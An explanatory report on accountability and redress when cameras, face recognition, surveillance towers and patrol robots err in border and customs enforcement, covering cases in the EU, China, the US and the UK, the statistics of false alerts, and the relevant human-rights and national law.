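# Accountability for Robots and AI in Border and Customs Enforcement

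## What these systems do and what answering for them means

Border and customs agencies use cameras, scanners, patrol robots and software to watch frontiers, check identities, question travellers and choose which bags and vehicles to open. Some of the software is artificial intelligence in the current sense, a statistical model trained on many examples, while some does little more than compare names or count days in a database. The machines carry no weapons, but their errors can lead to a detention, a search, a refused entry or the loss of a travel privilege.

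*Accountability* here means the duty of an identifiable body or person to explain a decision, correct it, and bear legal consequences if it was wrong. *Redress* is what the affected person can obtain: release, a corrected record, a review of the decision, or compensation. Several bodies are usually involved in a single border check, and much of the legal difficulty is finding out which of them owes the duty.

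### From the sensor to the record

In October 2026 border officers in Marseille wrongly told the British novelist Jojo Moyes, who had just flown in, that she had overstayed her permitted time in Europe. British visitors may spend up to 90 days in any 180 in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders, and Moyes had spent 23. Pasola reported the case for the consumer organisation Which? that November in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*. According to *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You*, from the travel publisher Frommer's, the Entry/Exit System (EES), the EU database that has replaced passport stamps for short-stay visitors, had no record of her leaving Portugal in May, so it kept adding days to her stay. A senior officer warned her that she risked a €10,000 fine and a two-year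 ban if she came back before sorting the matter out.

The process behind such a stop starts with a sensor. According to the official leaflet *Entry/Exit System (EES) Border Check Process* (2025), the traveller presents a passport and gives a facial image and fingerprints, and a border guard checks the details, asks questions and records the entry. If a camera or fingerprint reader is faulty, its maker may have to answer for it. If staff skip a step in a crowded hall, the agency that runs the crossing has to answer. Either fault could leave an exit like the one Moyes made from Portugal unrecorded.

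The software's output comes next, in this case a count of days past the limit. The software calculated correctly from an incorrect record, so the developer could truthfully say that the program had worked. Where the software is an AI system, EU law distinguishes the *provider*, which develops it or places it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

An officer then considers the output and decides whether to let the traveller through, ask for boarding cards, or order *secondary inspection*, which is further questioning or a search after the first check. The officer answers for how they use that discretion, and the agency answers for the training and instructions behind it. An officer who holds someone, searches a phone or refuses entry is using the state's power. Holding someone because of a wrong identity, record or suspicion, however briefly, is a *mistaken detention*.

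The record remained afterwards. Moyes hired an immigration lawyer, and Portuguese officials told Which? that they would need a lawyer-certified copy of her passport and proof of her exit before they could amend the data. An error made in Portugal had affected her in France, and she had to disprove it even though she had the least access to the system. Magnus Brunner, the EU's home affairs commissioner, blames the member states for the EES's problems. He told Politico that they had agreed to the system and had enough time to prepare, according to an October 2026 summary of the interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, havalimanlarında uygulanan Giriş/Çıkış Sistemi'ndeki aksaklıklardan üye ülkeleri sorumlu tuttu*.

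Records also pass between countries and agencies. When one country refuses a visitor as a security risk, officers elsewhere in the EES can see the refusal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks*. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses court records from Maine to show how data held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency for immigration arrests inside the country, can feed screening by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which staffs the ports of entry. A British police case illustrates the possible harm. Police had a photograph of a man named Choudhury only because officers had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Face recognition software later linked him to a burglary 100 miles away, and police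 arrested him again and now have a second photograph of him, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same scattering of responsibility in finance and online platforms. Developers know a model's weak points but not how customers will use it, customers may not know those weak points, and nobody controls the whole chain. They would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the system and add duties for those further up the chain. The machine cannot share the responsibility because, although engineers can alter it or switch it off, it has no career or liberty to lose. The consequences therefore fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in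 Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this an accountability asymmetry.

### Five functions, and what is left to a person

Border systems differ in what they produce and in how much they leave to an officer.

- **Patrol.** Robots, drones and camera towers report movement on land or at sea. People decide whether to send agents, and the agents decide whom to stop.
- **Identify.** Cameras, phone apps and automated passport gates (e-gates) compare faces, fingerprints or names with stored records. A gate can admit a traveller with no officer involved, so officers mostly judge the people whom the gate has rejected.
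- **Question.** Experimental systems put questions to travellers and score the answers for signs of lying. An officer decides how much weight the score deserves.
- **Assess risk.** Software checks passenger data against rules and lists before arrival. Sri Lanka's Threat Environment Rule Engine, which Diaz, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Integration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) into Border Management Systems*, describe, compiles a shortlist of passengers for officers to evaluate before they act.
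- **Inspect goods.** Scanners produce images of luggage, vehicles and containers, and software marks suspicious shapes. An officer decides whether to open them.

In most of these systems, a person makes the final decision, but only on cases the system has flagged, and by then the traveller is already under suspicion.

This is also how an unarmed system comes to coerce people. In August 2018 a man arriving at Washington Dulles airport from Brazil handed a CBP officer a French passport, and a face comparison system that had been running for three days showed that he did not match its photograph. *Facial Recognition Technology Catches Imposter at Airport, Officials Say* (Fleishman, 2018) reported the catch. Officers sent the man to secondary inspection and found an identity card from the Republic of Congo, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition nets first imposter at U.S. airport*.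 The alert was right, but an honest traveller whose face had changed since the photograph could have ended up in the same room, with no more freedom to leave. Name matching can also cause errors. In 2019 British e-gates were turning away innocent people whose names resembled those of wanted criminals, and Biometric Update's *UK dependence on biographic info causing delays at biometric airport eGates* noted that even a new passport would not help them.

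### How often an alert is right

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a set of numbers, called a template, and computes a score for how alike two templates are. *One-to-one matching* compares the traveller with a single stored photograph, usually the one in the passport, to verify a claimed identity. *One-to-many matching* compares the traveller with a database or *watchlist*, a list of people the system is set to flag, to find out who the traveller might be. The system reports a match when the score exceeds a cutoff called the *match threshold*. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic for internet policy, calls the result a "facial recognition claim", which is a good term because the match can be wrong.

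A search through a list needs a stricter threshold than a passport check to keep the risk of a false match the same, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, explain. The reason is multiplication. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the watchlist holds 1,000 faces. A traveller who is not on the list goes through 1,000 comparisons and so has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of setting off a *false alert*, a report that a person is on a list, or carries something suspicious, when that is untrue. Double the list and the false alerts roughly double. (Some people fare far worse than the average: in May 2026 the EES mistook identical twin sisters in Romania, according to the press digest *EU’s Entry-Exit border control system mistakenly identifies two identical twin sisters* (2026).)

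Now take an invented port with 10,000 travellers, of whom 2 are on the watchlist. That share, 2 in 10,000, is the *base rate*. The system detects 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On average it produces 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alerts and 0.001 × 9,998, or about 10, false ones. Of 11.8 alerts, 1.8 are right, which is roughly 15%. In general, with detection rate *d*, false alert rate *f* and base rate *b*:

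share of alerts that are right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table changes one thing at a time. The detection and false alert rates are again invented.

| Case | On the list, per 10,000 | Detection | False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Stricter threshold | 2 | 80% | 0.01% | 1.6 | 1 | 62% |
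| Looser threshold | 2 | 95% | 1% | 1.9 | 100 | 2% |
| Higher base rate | 20 | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Lower base rate | 0.2 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.18 | 10 | 2% |

A stricter threshold spares innocent people and lets one listed traveller in five walk past. Somebody has to choose that trade, and whoever sets the threshold ought to be able to defend it. The last two rows leave the machine untouched. The same software with the same settings is mostly right at one port and almost always wrong at another, because different people pass through. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore cannot tell an officer how far to trust an alert. (Measured error rates for face matching vary widely with the algorithm and the photograph.)

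Real base rates can be lower. eucrim's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* reports that the EES had recorded more than 45 million crossings by 30 March 2026, and The Brussels Times reports just over 600 refusals of people identified as security risks, or about 0.13 per 10,000 crossings. At that rate, about 1% of alerts would be right with the invented system's starting rates. Officers may have missed some people, so the true rate may be higher, but it would have to be about fifteen times higher to reach the example's 2 in 10,000. Refusals of all kinds are more common. Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* reports 43,728 among about 110 million travellers, or 4 in 10,000. A face search would find few of these people, since 16,383 of them were refused for lacking a sufficient reason for the trip.

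A system whose alerts are correct 15% of the time can still be useful. A 15% chance is ample reason for a second look at a passport but a poor reason to hold someone overnight, so much depends on the officer who takes that second look.

### The officer as a safeguard

Agencies usually answer worries about false alerts by pointing to *human review*, in which an officer checks the machine's output before it has consequences for the person. In a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people do this. They showed 12 pairs of photographs to each of 801 volunteers who had no training in face comparison. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as alike. Volunteers caught more than 90% of these false matches at the loosest security setting and about 80% at the strictest. Strict settings produce fewer false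 matches, but those that remain are pairs of people who really do look alike. Volunteers also recognised only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person. Their error rate on false matches varied nearly twofold depending on which of four about equally accurate algorithms had produced them.

If those strict-setting figures carried over to the invented port, review would cut the 10 false alerts to about 2 and the 1.8 true ones to 1.2. Around 36% of the remaining alerts would be correct, which is an improvement, but most of the people still under suspicion would be innocent. Trained officers would probably do better than the volunteers. On the other hand, the volunteers worked from passport-quality photographs and never saw the machine's result.

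Officers often do see it, but they may be prone to *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Reliable automation may make this bias worse, because it gives officers little practice in doubting the output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, cites earlier research in which people made more such errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying quality.

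The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on online crowd workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for border officers, who are professionals doing their own job, but an officer with a long queue may have as little time for each case as a crowd worker.

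So knowing that a human made the decision may do little to establish who should answer for it. Diaz and colleagues write that the second, human stage in Sri Lanka's system makes its entry decisions legally defensible, but that conclusion seems hasty. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, describes a woman who was arrested at a military base checkpoint while delivering food with her daughter. Maryland police had obtained warrants without anyone checking whether she could plausibly have been at the scene, and she spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped. People had made decisions at every stage. For human review to be a meaningful check, the officer needs to see why the system raised the alert, have other evidence and the time to weigh it, and be free to overrule the system without being penalised by superiors.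 If an agency provides none of these, the officer is only signing off on the system's output, and a complaint is better directed at the agency. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that where staff come to rubber-stamp a system's suggestions, the organisation must counter this through training and procedure.

### Explanation, correction, compensation, prevention

A wrongly flagged traveller may want four different things, and getting one of them does not bring the others.

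*Explanation* means learning which system raised the alert, what data it used, and who acted on it. Chathura de Silva, an AI specialist whom Diaz and colleagues interviewed, says that an officer, and later a court, should be able to trace an alert to its reason, such as an expired document or an unusual travel pattern. This is easy for software that follows written rules but hard for face recognition, which computes its score from patterns that no person can read directly.

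*Correction* changes the record or the decision. The Dutch border police, the Marechaussee, acknowledge in *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* that the EES can contain duplicate files, omit exits and record entries that differ from a person's real movements. They tell travellers how to request access, correction or erasure. A corrected file would let Moyes travel again but would not cover her legal costs.

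*Compensation* is money for a detention, a missed flight or a legal bill, and the right to it varies greatly between countries. In some places, *sovereign immunity*, the rule that a state can be sued for damages only where it has consented, blocks the claim before a judge considers the facts.

*Prevention* is owed to future travellers. It covers testing, sensible thresholds, audits and the ability to switch a system off. Canada's border agency, for example, examines the training data of new AI systems and plans "pause scenarios", in which it can halt a system without closing the crossing. Prevention and compensation should support each other, since an agency that pays for its mistakes has a reason to make fewer. DeBardeleben cautions that liability can affect a machine's action only through controls that somebody installed beforehand, and that without them it applies only after the action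 has been taken.

All four must be directed at someone. Melanie Fink, a legal scholar whom Diaz and colleagues also interviewed, worries that responsibility is spread among national governments, EU agencies and contractors. One remedy that came out of the interview is a common forum where people could complain without first working out which of these bodies had harmed them. The forum would still need the power to bind whichever body was at fault, and states have been slow to give up such power.

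### The rights at stake

These claims rest on rights in three main texts. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty that China has signed but not ratified. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds the United Kingdom, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law. All three protect liberty (Article 9 of the Covenant, 5 of the Convention and 6 of the Charter), privacy (Article 17, Article 8, and Articles 7 and 8), equal treatment (Articles 26, 14 and 21) and the right to an effective remedy (Articles 2, 13 and 47). A mistaken detention affects liberty, a face scan affects privacy, and software that errs more often for some groups affects equal treatment. The right to a remedy entitles people to have somebody with power look into their complaint. But states give border officers wider powers than police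 usually have. Officers at a port can commonly stop, question and search people they do not suspect of anything, and in the United States the border search exception exempts many of those searches from the usual warrant requirement. The European Convention itself lists preventing unauthorised entry among the lawful grounds for detention. A traveller who proves that an alert was false has therefore not yet proved that the stop was unlawful, because the officer may not have needed an alert to make it.

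## Robots and watchtowers that patrol borders

Patrol machines seldom identify people. They report that someone is present or has stood too long in one place, and officers then find out who it is. This makes their errors harder to define than a mistaken face match. For example, the software on a tower in the Arizona desert can correctly detect a person on a hillside who turns out to be a rancher mending a fence. China's best-known patrol project would put humanoid robots inside a crossing, among travellers carrying passports, while the American towers stand mostly in open country between crossings, where people have not yet shown anyone a document.

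### The Fangchenggang humanoids

In November 2025 the Shenzhen manufacturer UBTECH won a contract worth 264 million yuan, about $37 million, in Fangchenggang, a coastal city in the Guangxi region beside Vietnam. It would mainly supply the Walker S2, an adult-sized humanoid robot that changes its own batteries. Under the plans described in IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public*, some robots would guide queues, direct vehicles and answer travellers' questions, while others would patrol corridors and waiting areas and alert officials to crowding or blocked exits. In the cargo lanes, robots would check container numbers and seals. *UBTECH Walker S2 humanoids move toward border deployment*, on the trade site Humanoid.guide, describes this as assistance and monitoring rather than enforcement, with human staff taking over when a robot finds a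 problem.

UBTech's contract is for a humanoid robot data collection and testing centre and an AI education project, with robot deliveries due that December, according to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*. Business Recorder's *Humanoid robots to trial guiding crowds at Chinese border crossings* (2025) names a robotics testing centre near the border as the buyer and lists border management as one of several uses to be tested, along with logistics and factory patrols. ForkLog, a technology news site relaying the South China Morning Post, names the same buyer. IBTimes UK says UBTech contracted with the Chinese government, which is at best a loose description of a centre that the city set up.

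Staff at a data collection centre take robots through the same tasks repeatedly, and the recordings are used to train the robots' software. Such centres are good customers for UBTECH. TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) reports an earlier order, worth 126 million yuan, for another data collection and testing project in Guangxi.

The Fangchenggang centre was running by October 2026, but none of the accounts cited here shows a humanoid dealing with travellers at the border crossing. 新华网's *活力中国调研行丨广西防城港* (2026), a photo report from the state news agency Xinhua, shows employees collecting robot data at the centre. At the same project's education base, humanoids danced for guests, carried objects and swapped their batteries, and residents played chess against a robot. None of the captions mentions a border crossing. UBTECH delivered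 1,079 full-sized humanoids in 2025, and Shenzhen Government Online's *UBTECH Robotics leads global market* (2026) reports that they are used in car making, logistics and semiconductor production. UBTECH (2025) also described industrial uses when it announced the start of mass deliveries. According to *UBTech*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, the company said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker.

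Border police elsewhere in China do use robots. At Shenzhen's Huanggang port a humanoid patrols beside officers at night, and 吴 and 张 (2026), in *深圳边检数智赋能便捷通关*, report that its sensors pick out stranded travellers and "abnormal loitering". At Erenhot, on the Mongolian border, an officer named Zhang Junwang built a robot of about 6.5 kilograms that clings to the side of a railway carriage with electromagnets. It sends back video, carries an officer's voice and raises alerts along the five kilometres between the platform and the border checkpoint, a stretch for which each train used to need six officers. 正北方网's *国门“战友”上线！一台智能监护机器人，解锁列车执勤新模式* (2026) quotes Zhang as saying that it has covered more than 500 trains without a fault. (The claim concerns breakdowns. How many of its alerts were false is a separate matter, on which Zhang gives no figure.)

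At Friendship Pass, on the Vietnamese border inland from Fangchenggang, drivers scan a document, a fingerprint and their face. Software compares these with records made in advance, and an officer confirms the result before the barrier lifts. 鄢 (2026) reports in *活力中国调研行｜千年古关的“加速度* that the check now takes as little as 15 seconds instead of about a minute, and that one officer covers three lanes instead of one. This leaves the officer less attention for each driver. The lanes have also been open to Vietnamese drivers since January 2026.

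### Who deploys a borrowed robot

Travellers can take complaints about the Huanggang robot to the border police, who patrol with it. At Erenhot, a single police station is both provider and deployer, in the EU's terms. But a Walker S2 on trial at the Fangchenggang crossing would involve at least three bodies: UBTECH, the robot centre that bought it, and the immigration inspection station whose officers run the hall. The centre would presumably own the machine and keep its recordings. The station could then deny responsibility on the grounds that it only hosted an experiment, and the centre could do the same on the grounds that it never stopped any travellers.

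Chinese law settles part of this by basing liability on whose power was used. Under Article 7 of the State Compensation Law, an agency that entrusts its administrative power to another organisation is liable for what that organisation does with it. If the station asked the centre to patrol the waiting hall, and officers then held people the robot flagged, the station would be liable for the detentions, regardless of who owned the robot.

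Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody has put the arrangement between station and centre in writing. Suppose a technician from the centre sees an alert and tells a traveller to wait, and she waits two hours because she takes the technician for an official. The station will deny having entrusted anything to anyone. She is left with the Civil Code, which makes a person who unlawfully restricts someone's freedom of movement liable (Article 1011) and a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product (Article 1202). It would also matter whether the robot ran on AI or under remote control that day. UBTECH did not tell reporters which the machines would use, according to Business Recorder. If the robot was remotely controlled, it had an operator, whose employer is responsible for the operator's actions. If it ran on AI, she would need to know who chose the settings that flagged two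 hours on a bench as suspicious. A written agreement between station and centre, published before the trial, could spare her most of these difficulties.

### What a wrongly stopped traveller could claim in China

Suppose a robot flags a woman for loitering while she waits for her brother. An officer questions her, suspects her of helping someone cross illegally, holds her for 20 hours and lets her go. The redress she can obtain depends heavily on her nationality.

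As a Chinese citizen, she can sue the station under the Administrative Litigation Law, normally within six months, and ask the court to declare the detention unlawful. The law puts the burden of proof on the station (Article 34), which must produce the evidence it acted on. If it produces none in time, the court treats the decision as having had no evidence behind it. The station may not collect new evidence from her or from witnesses once the case has begun. If its only evidence is a log entry reading "abnormal loitering", she has a decent case, at least in principle.

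She can claim compensation under the State Compensation Law, which covers unlawful detention by administrative agencies (Article 3). She can add the claim to her lawsuit or take it to the station first. If she goes to the station first, it has two months to decide, and she has three more to go to court if it refuses or offers too little. Compensation for each day of detention is set at the previous year's average daily wage. The Supreme People's Court put that at 475.52 yuan in May 2025, so she would receive less than $70 for her 20 hours. The law also provides for an apology if she suffered mental harm, but she can get money for distress only if the consequences were serious, such as a diagnosed mental disorder or grave damage to her career or family life.

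All of this applies only if the detention was unlawful. China's Exit and Entry Administration Law lets officers question people on the spot and continue questioning them if they suspect an illegal crossing. The People's Police Law allows 24 hours for continued questioning, or 48 with approval. If an officer had their own reason to suspect her, the officer was acting within those powers even though she had done nothing. Chinese courts also work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so it is doubtful that any suit against the police would succeed.

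If she is Vietnamese, she cannot challenge the detention in court. Under Article 64 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, a foreigner who objects to continued questioning or detention can only apply for administrative reconsideration, a review by a higher authority whose decision is final. She can sue for compensation only if that authority finds the detention unlawful. If the officers had refused her entry instead, Article 25 would have let them do so without giving a reason. A patrol robot at this crossing would mostly encounter foreigners, so many of its mistakes would affect people who cannot make the station prove its case in court.

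### How a tower sends an agent

Many of these machines already operate on the US-Mexico border. In July 2020 CBP turned its Autonomous Surveillance Towers from a trial into a permanent programme. The Californian defence company Anduril makes the towers, and the Border Patrol, the branch of CBP that polices the land between crossings, uses them.

1. Radar on the tower sweeps the surrounding land and registers something moving. At this stage it has a position and a speed, which a deer could also produce.
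2. Software turns a camera towards that position.
3. An image model, trained on many labelled pictures, classifies the object as a person, a vehicle or an animal. As with face matching, the system reports only scores above a chosen cutoff.
4. The software tracks the object by linking each new image or radar return to the one before, and draws its path on a map.
5. An agent at a screen receives the alert with the image and the location, and judges whether it deserves a response.
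6. If it does, agents in the field get the position and drive or walk there. They look at whoever they find, and decide whether to talk to the person, detain them or leave.

Tracking errors are worse for people than a classification error such as labeling a cow as a person, which sends agents on an unnecessary drive but harms nobody. If two groups pass behind the same ridge, the software may attach the first group's path to the second, and agents will then stop people who were never near the place where the alert began. The agent at the screen is unlikely to catch this error because the picture will show people, matching the label.

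Congress has made this kind of automation a condition of funding. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, gave CBP about $6.2 billion for several kinds of border technology. Section 90004 bars CBP from spending any of that money on surveillance towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has tested and accepted them as delivering autonomous capabilities. The section defines an autonomous system as one that applies artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or other algorithms to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time", so that it can make operational adjustments "without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control".

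The adjustments are actions such as turning a camera, so the definition does not let a machine decide whether to stop someone. The section specifies what a tower must be able to do without people, but not what people must do with the result. For example, it does not require an agent to look at an alert before others set off. It also sets no numerical standard for "accurately," and CBP, which wants the towers, also tests them. An "item of interest" need not be a person who has broken a law.

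### Robot dogs and the Phantom

CBP's towers are stationary, and Homeland Security has looked for machines that can move. In February 2022 its research directorate described tests of four-legged robots made by Ghost Robotics. The robots carried cameras but no weapons, and they walked over sand, rock and stairs, partly under remote control and partly along programmed routes. *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the manufacturer was working with another firm to mount weapons on its robots, and that a buyer can arm a robot after the purchase.

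In August 2026 the San Francisco company Foundation proposed using its humanoid robot, the Phantom, for surveillance of the southern border. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the company had shown the technology to Homeland Security officials and was starting to negotiate contracts with national security bodies. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) reports that the department told Fox News it had no "non-contractual agreements, pilots, or active prime contracts" with Foundation. This wording does not rule out a subcontract, though there is no evidence of one. Foundation does have $24 million in federal research contracts to evaluate uses that include logistics, inspection and weapons handling, and it has sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for logistics demonstrations. The existing model cannot cope with bad weather, but Pathak promised a waterproof and dustproof one later in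 the year.

Foundation plans for the Phantom to patrol on its own, identify suspicious activity and alert officers, who would make any enforcement decision. It would do more than the towers, whose software reports a person and leaves the agent to decide whether that person is suspicious. A machine that reports suspicious activity takes over part of the judgement that the law expects of the officer. The same is true of the Huanggang robot when it reports "abnormal loitering". Somebody at the company or the agency has to decide which behaviour counts as suspicious, and anyone stopped as a result would want to know who decided and what they chose.

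### The proposed rules for mobile sentry devices

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that CBP add a chapter to its use-of-force policy before such robots go from testing to deployment. It defines a mobile sentry device as any remotely controlled, semi-autonomous or autonomous mobile technology used for surveillance, such as a self-driving car, legged robot or quadcopter drone. Force applied by a device would never count as reasonable, even with an officer at the controls. Devices could not stop vehicles, detain or arrest anyone, or threaten to do so, and would have to stay at least two feet away from everyone except their operators. They could drop off water, food or medical supplies at that distance. They could also connect a person to an officer by sound or video after signalling, perhaps with a ringing tone, that the call was about to start. A committee with members from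 CBP's National Use of Force Review Board, migrant rights groups and border residents would review new technology.

The memo begins its case for these rules with American Civil Liberties Union figures on migrant deaths between 2010 and 2021 that involved an on-duty CBP officer or agent. In 22% of them, the cause was medical distress that had begun before the officer arrived, and a robot that found people earlier might have saved some. Another 44% resulted directly from a pursuit by vehicle or on foot. The memo also argues that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong model because it assumes armed machines facing enemy combatants, while border patrols encounter civilians. This seems right. The memo's choice to ignore a robot's degree of autonomy also seems right, because a person cornered by a robot is little better off if a human is steering it.

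The proposal's weak point is enforcement, because CBP would apply the chapter to itself, through its supervisors and review boards, and could amend it when it became inconvenient. An internal policy does not normally give outsiders a right to sue. The memo criticises robot makers for user policies that forbid harm but have no enforcement mechanism, yet its own proposal would have much the same defect. It suggests purchasing clauses with fines for devices that CBP uses for anything but humanitarian purposes, but a purchasing contract binds the seller, and CBP decides how the devices are used. A statute would be stronger. The 2025 tower provision makes autonomy a condition of tower funding, and Congress could similarly make a ban on detention by machine a condition of robot funding.

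The draft also has gaps. The memo concludes that devices should serve only as humanitarian aids and never pursue anyone, but its proposed policy language includes neither rule. The definition permits surveillance, and the text does not mention pursuit. Omitting pursuit is serious given the 44% figure. Two feet is also a short distance, because a robot that far from someone in a narrow passage blocks the way without touching them. The definition excludes fixed towers because they do not move. The chapter would regulate what the machine does to a person's body, but the more likely harm is an alert that brings armed agents. The draft has no provisions on how accurate an alert must be, how long CBP must keep the recording, or what a wrongly stopped person may ask for.

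### Whether an alert can justify a stop

An agent on a ranch road twenty miles inland has less freedom to stop people than an officer at a port. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a roving patrol may stop a vehicle away from the border only if specific facts reasonably suggest that it carries people who are in the country illegally. Agents may question anyone willing to talk, but they need reasonable suspicion to hold a person, even briefly.

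*United States v. Arvizu* (2002) is probably the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a border watchtower. In 1998 a magnetic sensor on a back road in Arizona detected a passing vehicle, and an agent drove out to meet it. He found a minivan on a route that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint, during the agents' shift change. The driver slowed sharply and sat stiffly without looking at him, and the children in the back waved in an odd, mechanical way. The van was registered to an address a few blocks from the border. The agent stopped it and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. A lower court dismissed most of the facts behind the stop one by one as innocent. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had to be weighed together, and that together they justified the stop. The sensor alert brought the agent to the van, but most of the other facts supporting the stop came from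 his own observations.

A government lawyer might reply that modern towers are far better than a magnetic sensor, and cite *Florida v. Harris* (2013). In that case, the Court allowed police to rely on the alert of a drug detection dog that had performed well in controlled tests, unless the defendant could undermine those results. But the dog is trained to find drugs that are illegal to possess, while the tower detects people walking in the desert, which is legal. The share of walkers who crossed illegally therefore matters even if the tower never mistakes an animal for a person. If 2 of 20 people walking in a valley at night have just crossed the border illegally and the rest are hunters and ranch hands, agents who stopped everyone the tower reported would be wrong nine times out of ten.

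An alert that shows only that a person is present should therefore not be enough for a stop inland. But if the radar tracked someone continuously from the Mexican side over the line, far from any official crossing, and the agents met that same person at the end of the track, they have the kind of specific fact that *Brignoni-Ponce* requires. In practice, agents will rarely have to rely on the alert alone, because they can nearly always add that the area is close to the border and that smugglers use it. *Arvizu* allows judges to weigh such facts together, and a judge who hears only the agent's account may not learn how much of the suspicion came from software.

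To test it, a court would need records that the agent's report is unlikely to contain:

- the radar track and video from first detection to the stop, with times, and with any gap where the software lost the person and picked somebody up again;
- the label and its score, the cutoff in force that night and the version of the software;
- what the agent at the screen saw, and the message that went to the field;
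- what the field agents observed for themselves before they detained anyone;
- maintenance logs, and test results from similar ground and weather;
- how often alerts from that tower had led agents to people who were there lawfully.

Maintenance logs matter because many of a tower system's cameras can be broken at once. In October 2024, NBC News reported that about 150 of 500 cameras on an older set of towers were out of order, according to an internal Border Patrol memo.

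The law gives agencies only a modest incentive to keep such records. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped a defendant violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith, so overwriting old video on a schedule usually won't violate it. Most claims for money would be against the United States itself, and the tower's maker may share the government's immunity. Many people whom agents stop will not face a criminal trial. They go into deportation proceedings, where *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) generally lets the government use evidence from an unlawful stop unless the violation was egregious, or into expedited removal, in which an immigration officer can order them out of the country without a hearing before a judge.

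## Facial recognition at ports and airports

Agencies use cameras to identify people at ports and airports in two ways. British officials at the ferry port of Holyhead, in north Wales, compared every arriving face with a watchlist. Almost nobody should match such a list, so the main concern is false alerts. American officials compare each traveller with photographs of the people they expect on that flight or ship. Since almost everybody at an airport should match, the common error there is failing to recognise an honest traveller.

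### The Holyhead trials

In November 2025 the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement branch, which finds and removes people who have no right to be in the country, tested live facial recognition at Holyhead, scanning people as they walked past a camera. South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police managed the trial, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. Most ferry passengers at Holyhead come from Dublin, and officers do not routinely check immigration status on journeys within the Common Travel Area, which includes Britain and Ireland. The Home Office had intelligence that people were using the route to return in breach of deportation orders, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* for the trials.

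The watchlist held people with deportation orders still in force and people wanted for immigration-related crimes. Software from the Japanese company NEC produced an alert when a face scored above 0.64 against a photograph on the list. An officer then compared the passenger with the photograph and approached the passenger only if the officer judged that they matched. Officers were supposed to explain the stop, hand over a leaflet, and let the passenger travel on if they found no offence.

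The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) lists eight deployments over six days. The first covered ten sailings with one camera and a watchlist of 1,942 people. The other seven used two cameras and a watchlist of up to 4,868. Some were very short, including one in the middle of the night that lasted four minutes, during which 144 people walked past. In total, the cameras recorded 7,512 faces and the software raised two alerts, both of which the Home Office counts as correct. Officers made one arrest. Police technical support and preparation of the watchlist cost £50,000 for the six days, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Holyhead Port* (2026), which works out to £25,000 for each person the system found.

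Immigration Enforcement returned for three days in February 2026 with a list of 6,535 people. It scanned thousands more passengers and found no matches, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. But officers arrested two people, and the Home Office did not explain how the arrests were related to the cameras.

### How much a clean record proves

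A false alert is a rare event, and 7,512 faces is a small sample in which to look for one. Suppose the software wrongly flags each innocent passenger with probability *p*. The chance of scanning *n* passengers without a single false alert is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after the November trial, set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)⁷⁵¹² = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 7,512 ≈ 0.04%

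Software that wrongly flagged 1 passenger in 2,500 would therefore get through a trial of this size without a false alert about one time in twenty. The result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 400 false alerts per million passengers. It is still strong evidence that the software met the police's target of at most 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of a trial with no false alerts would have been less than 1 in 1,800.

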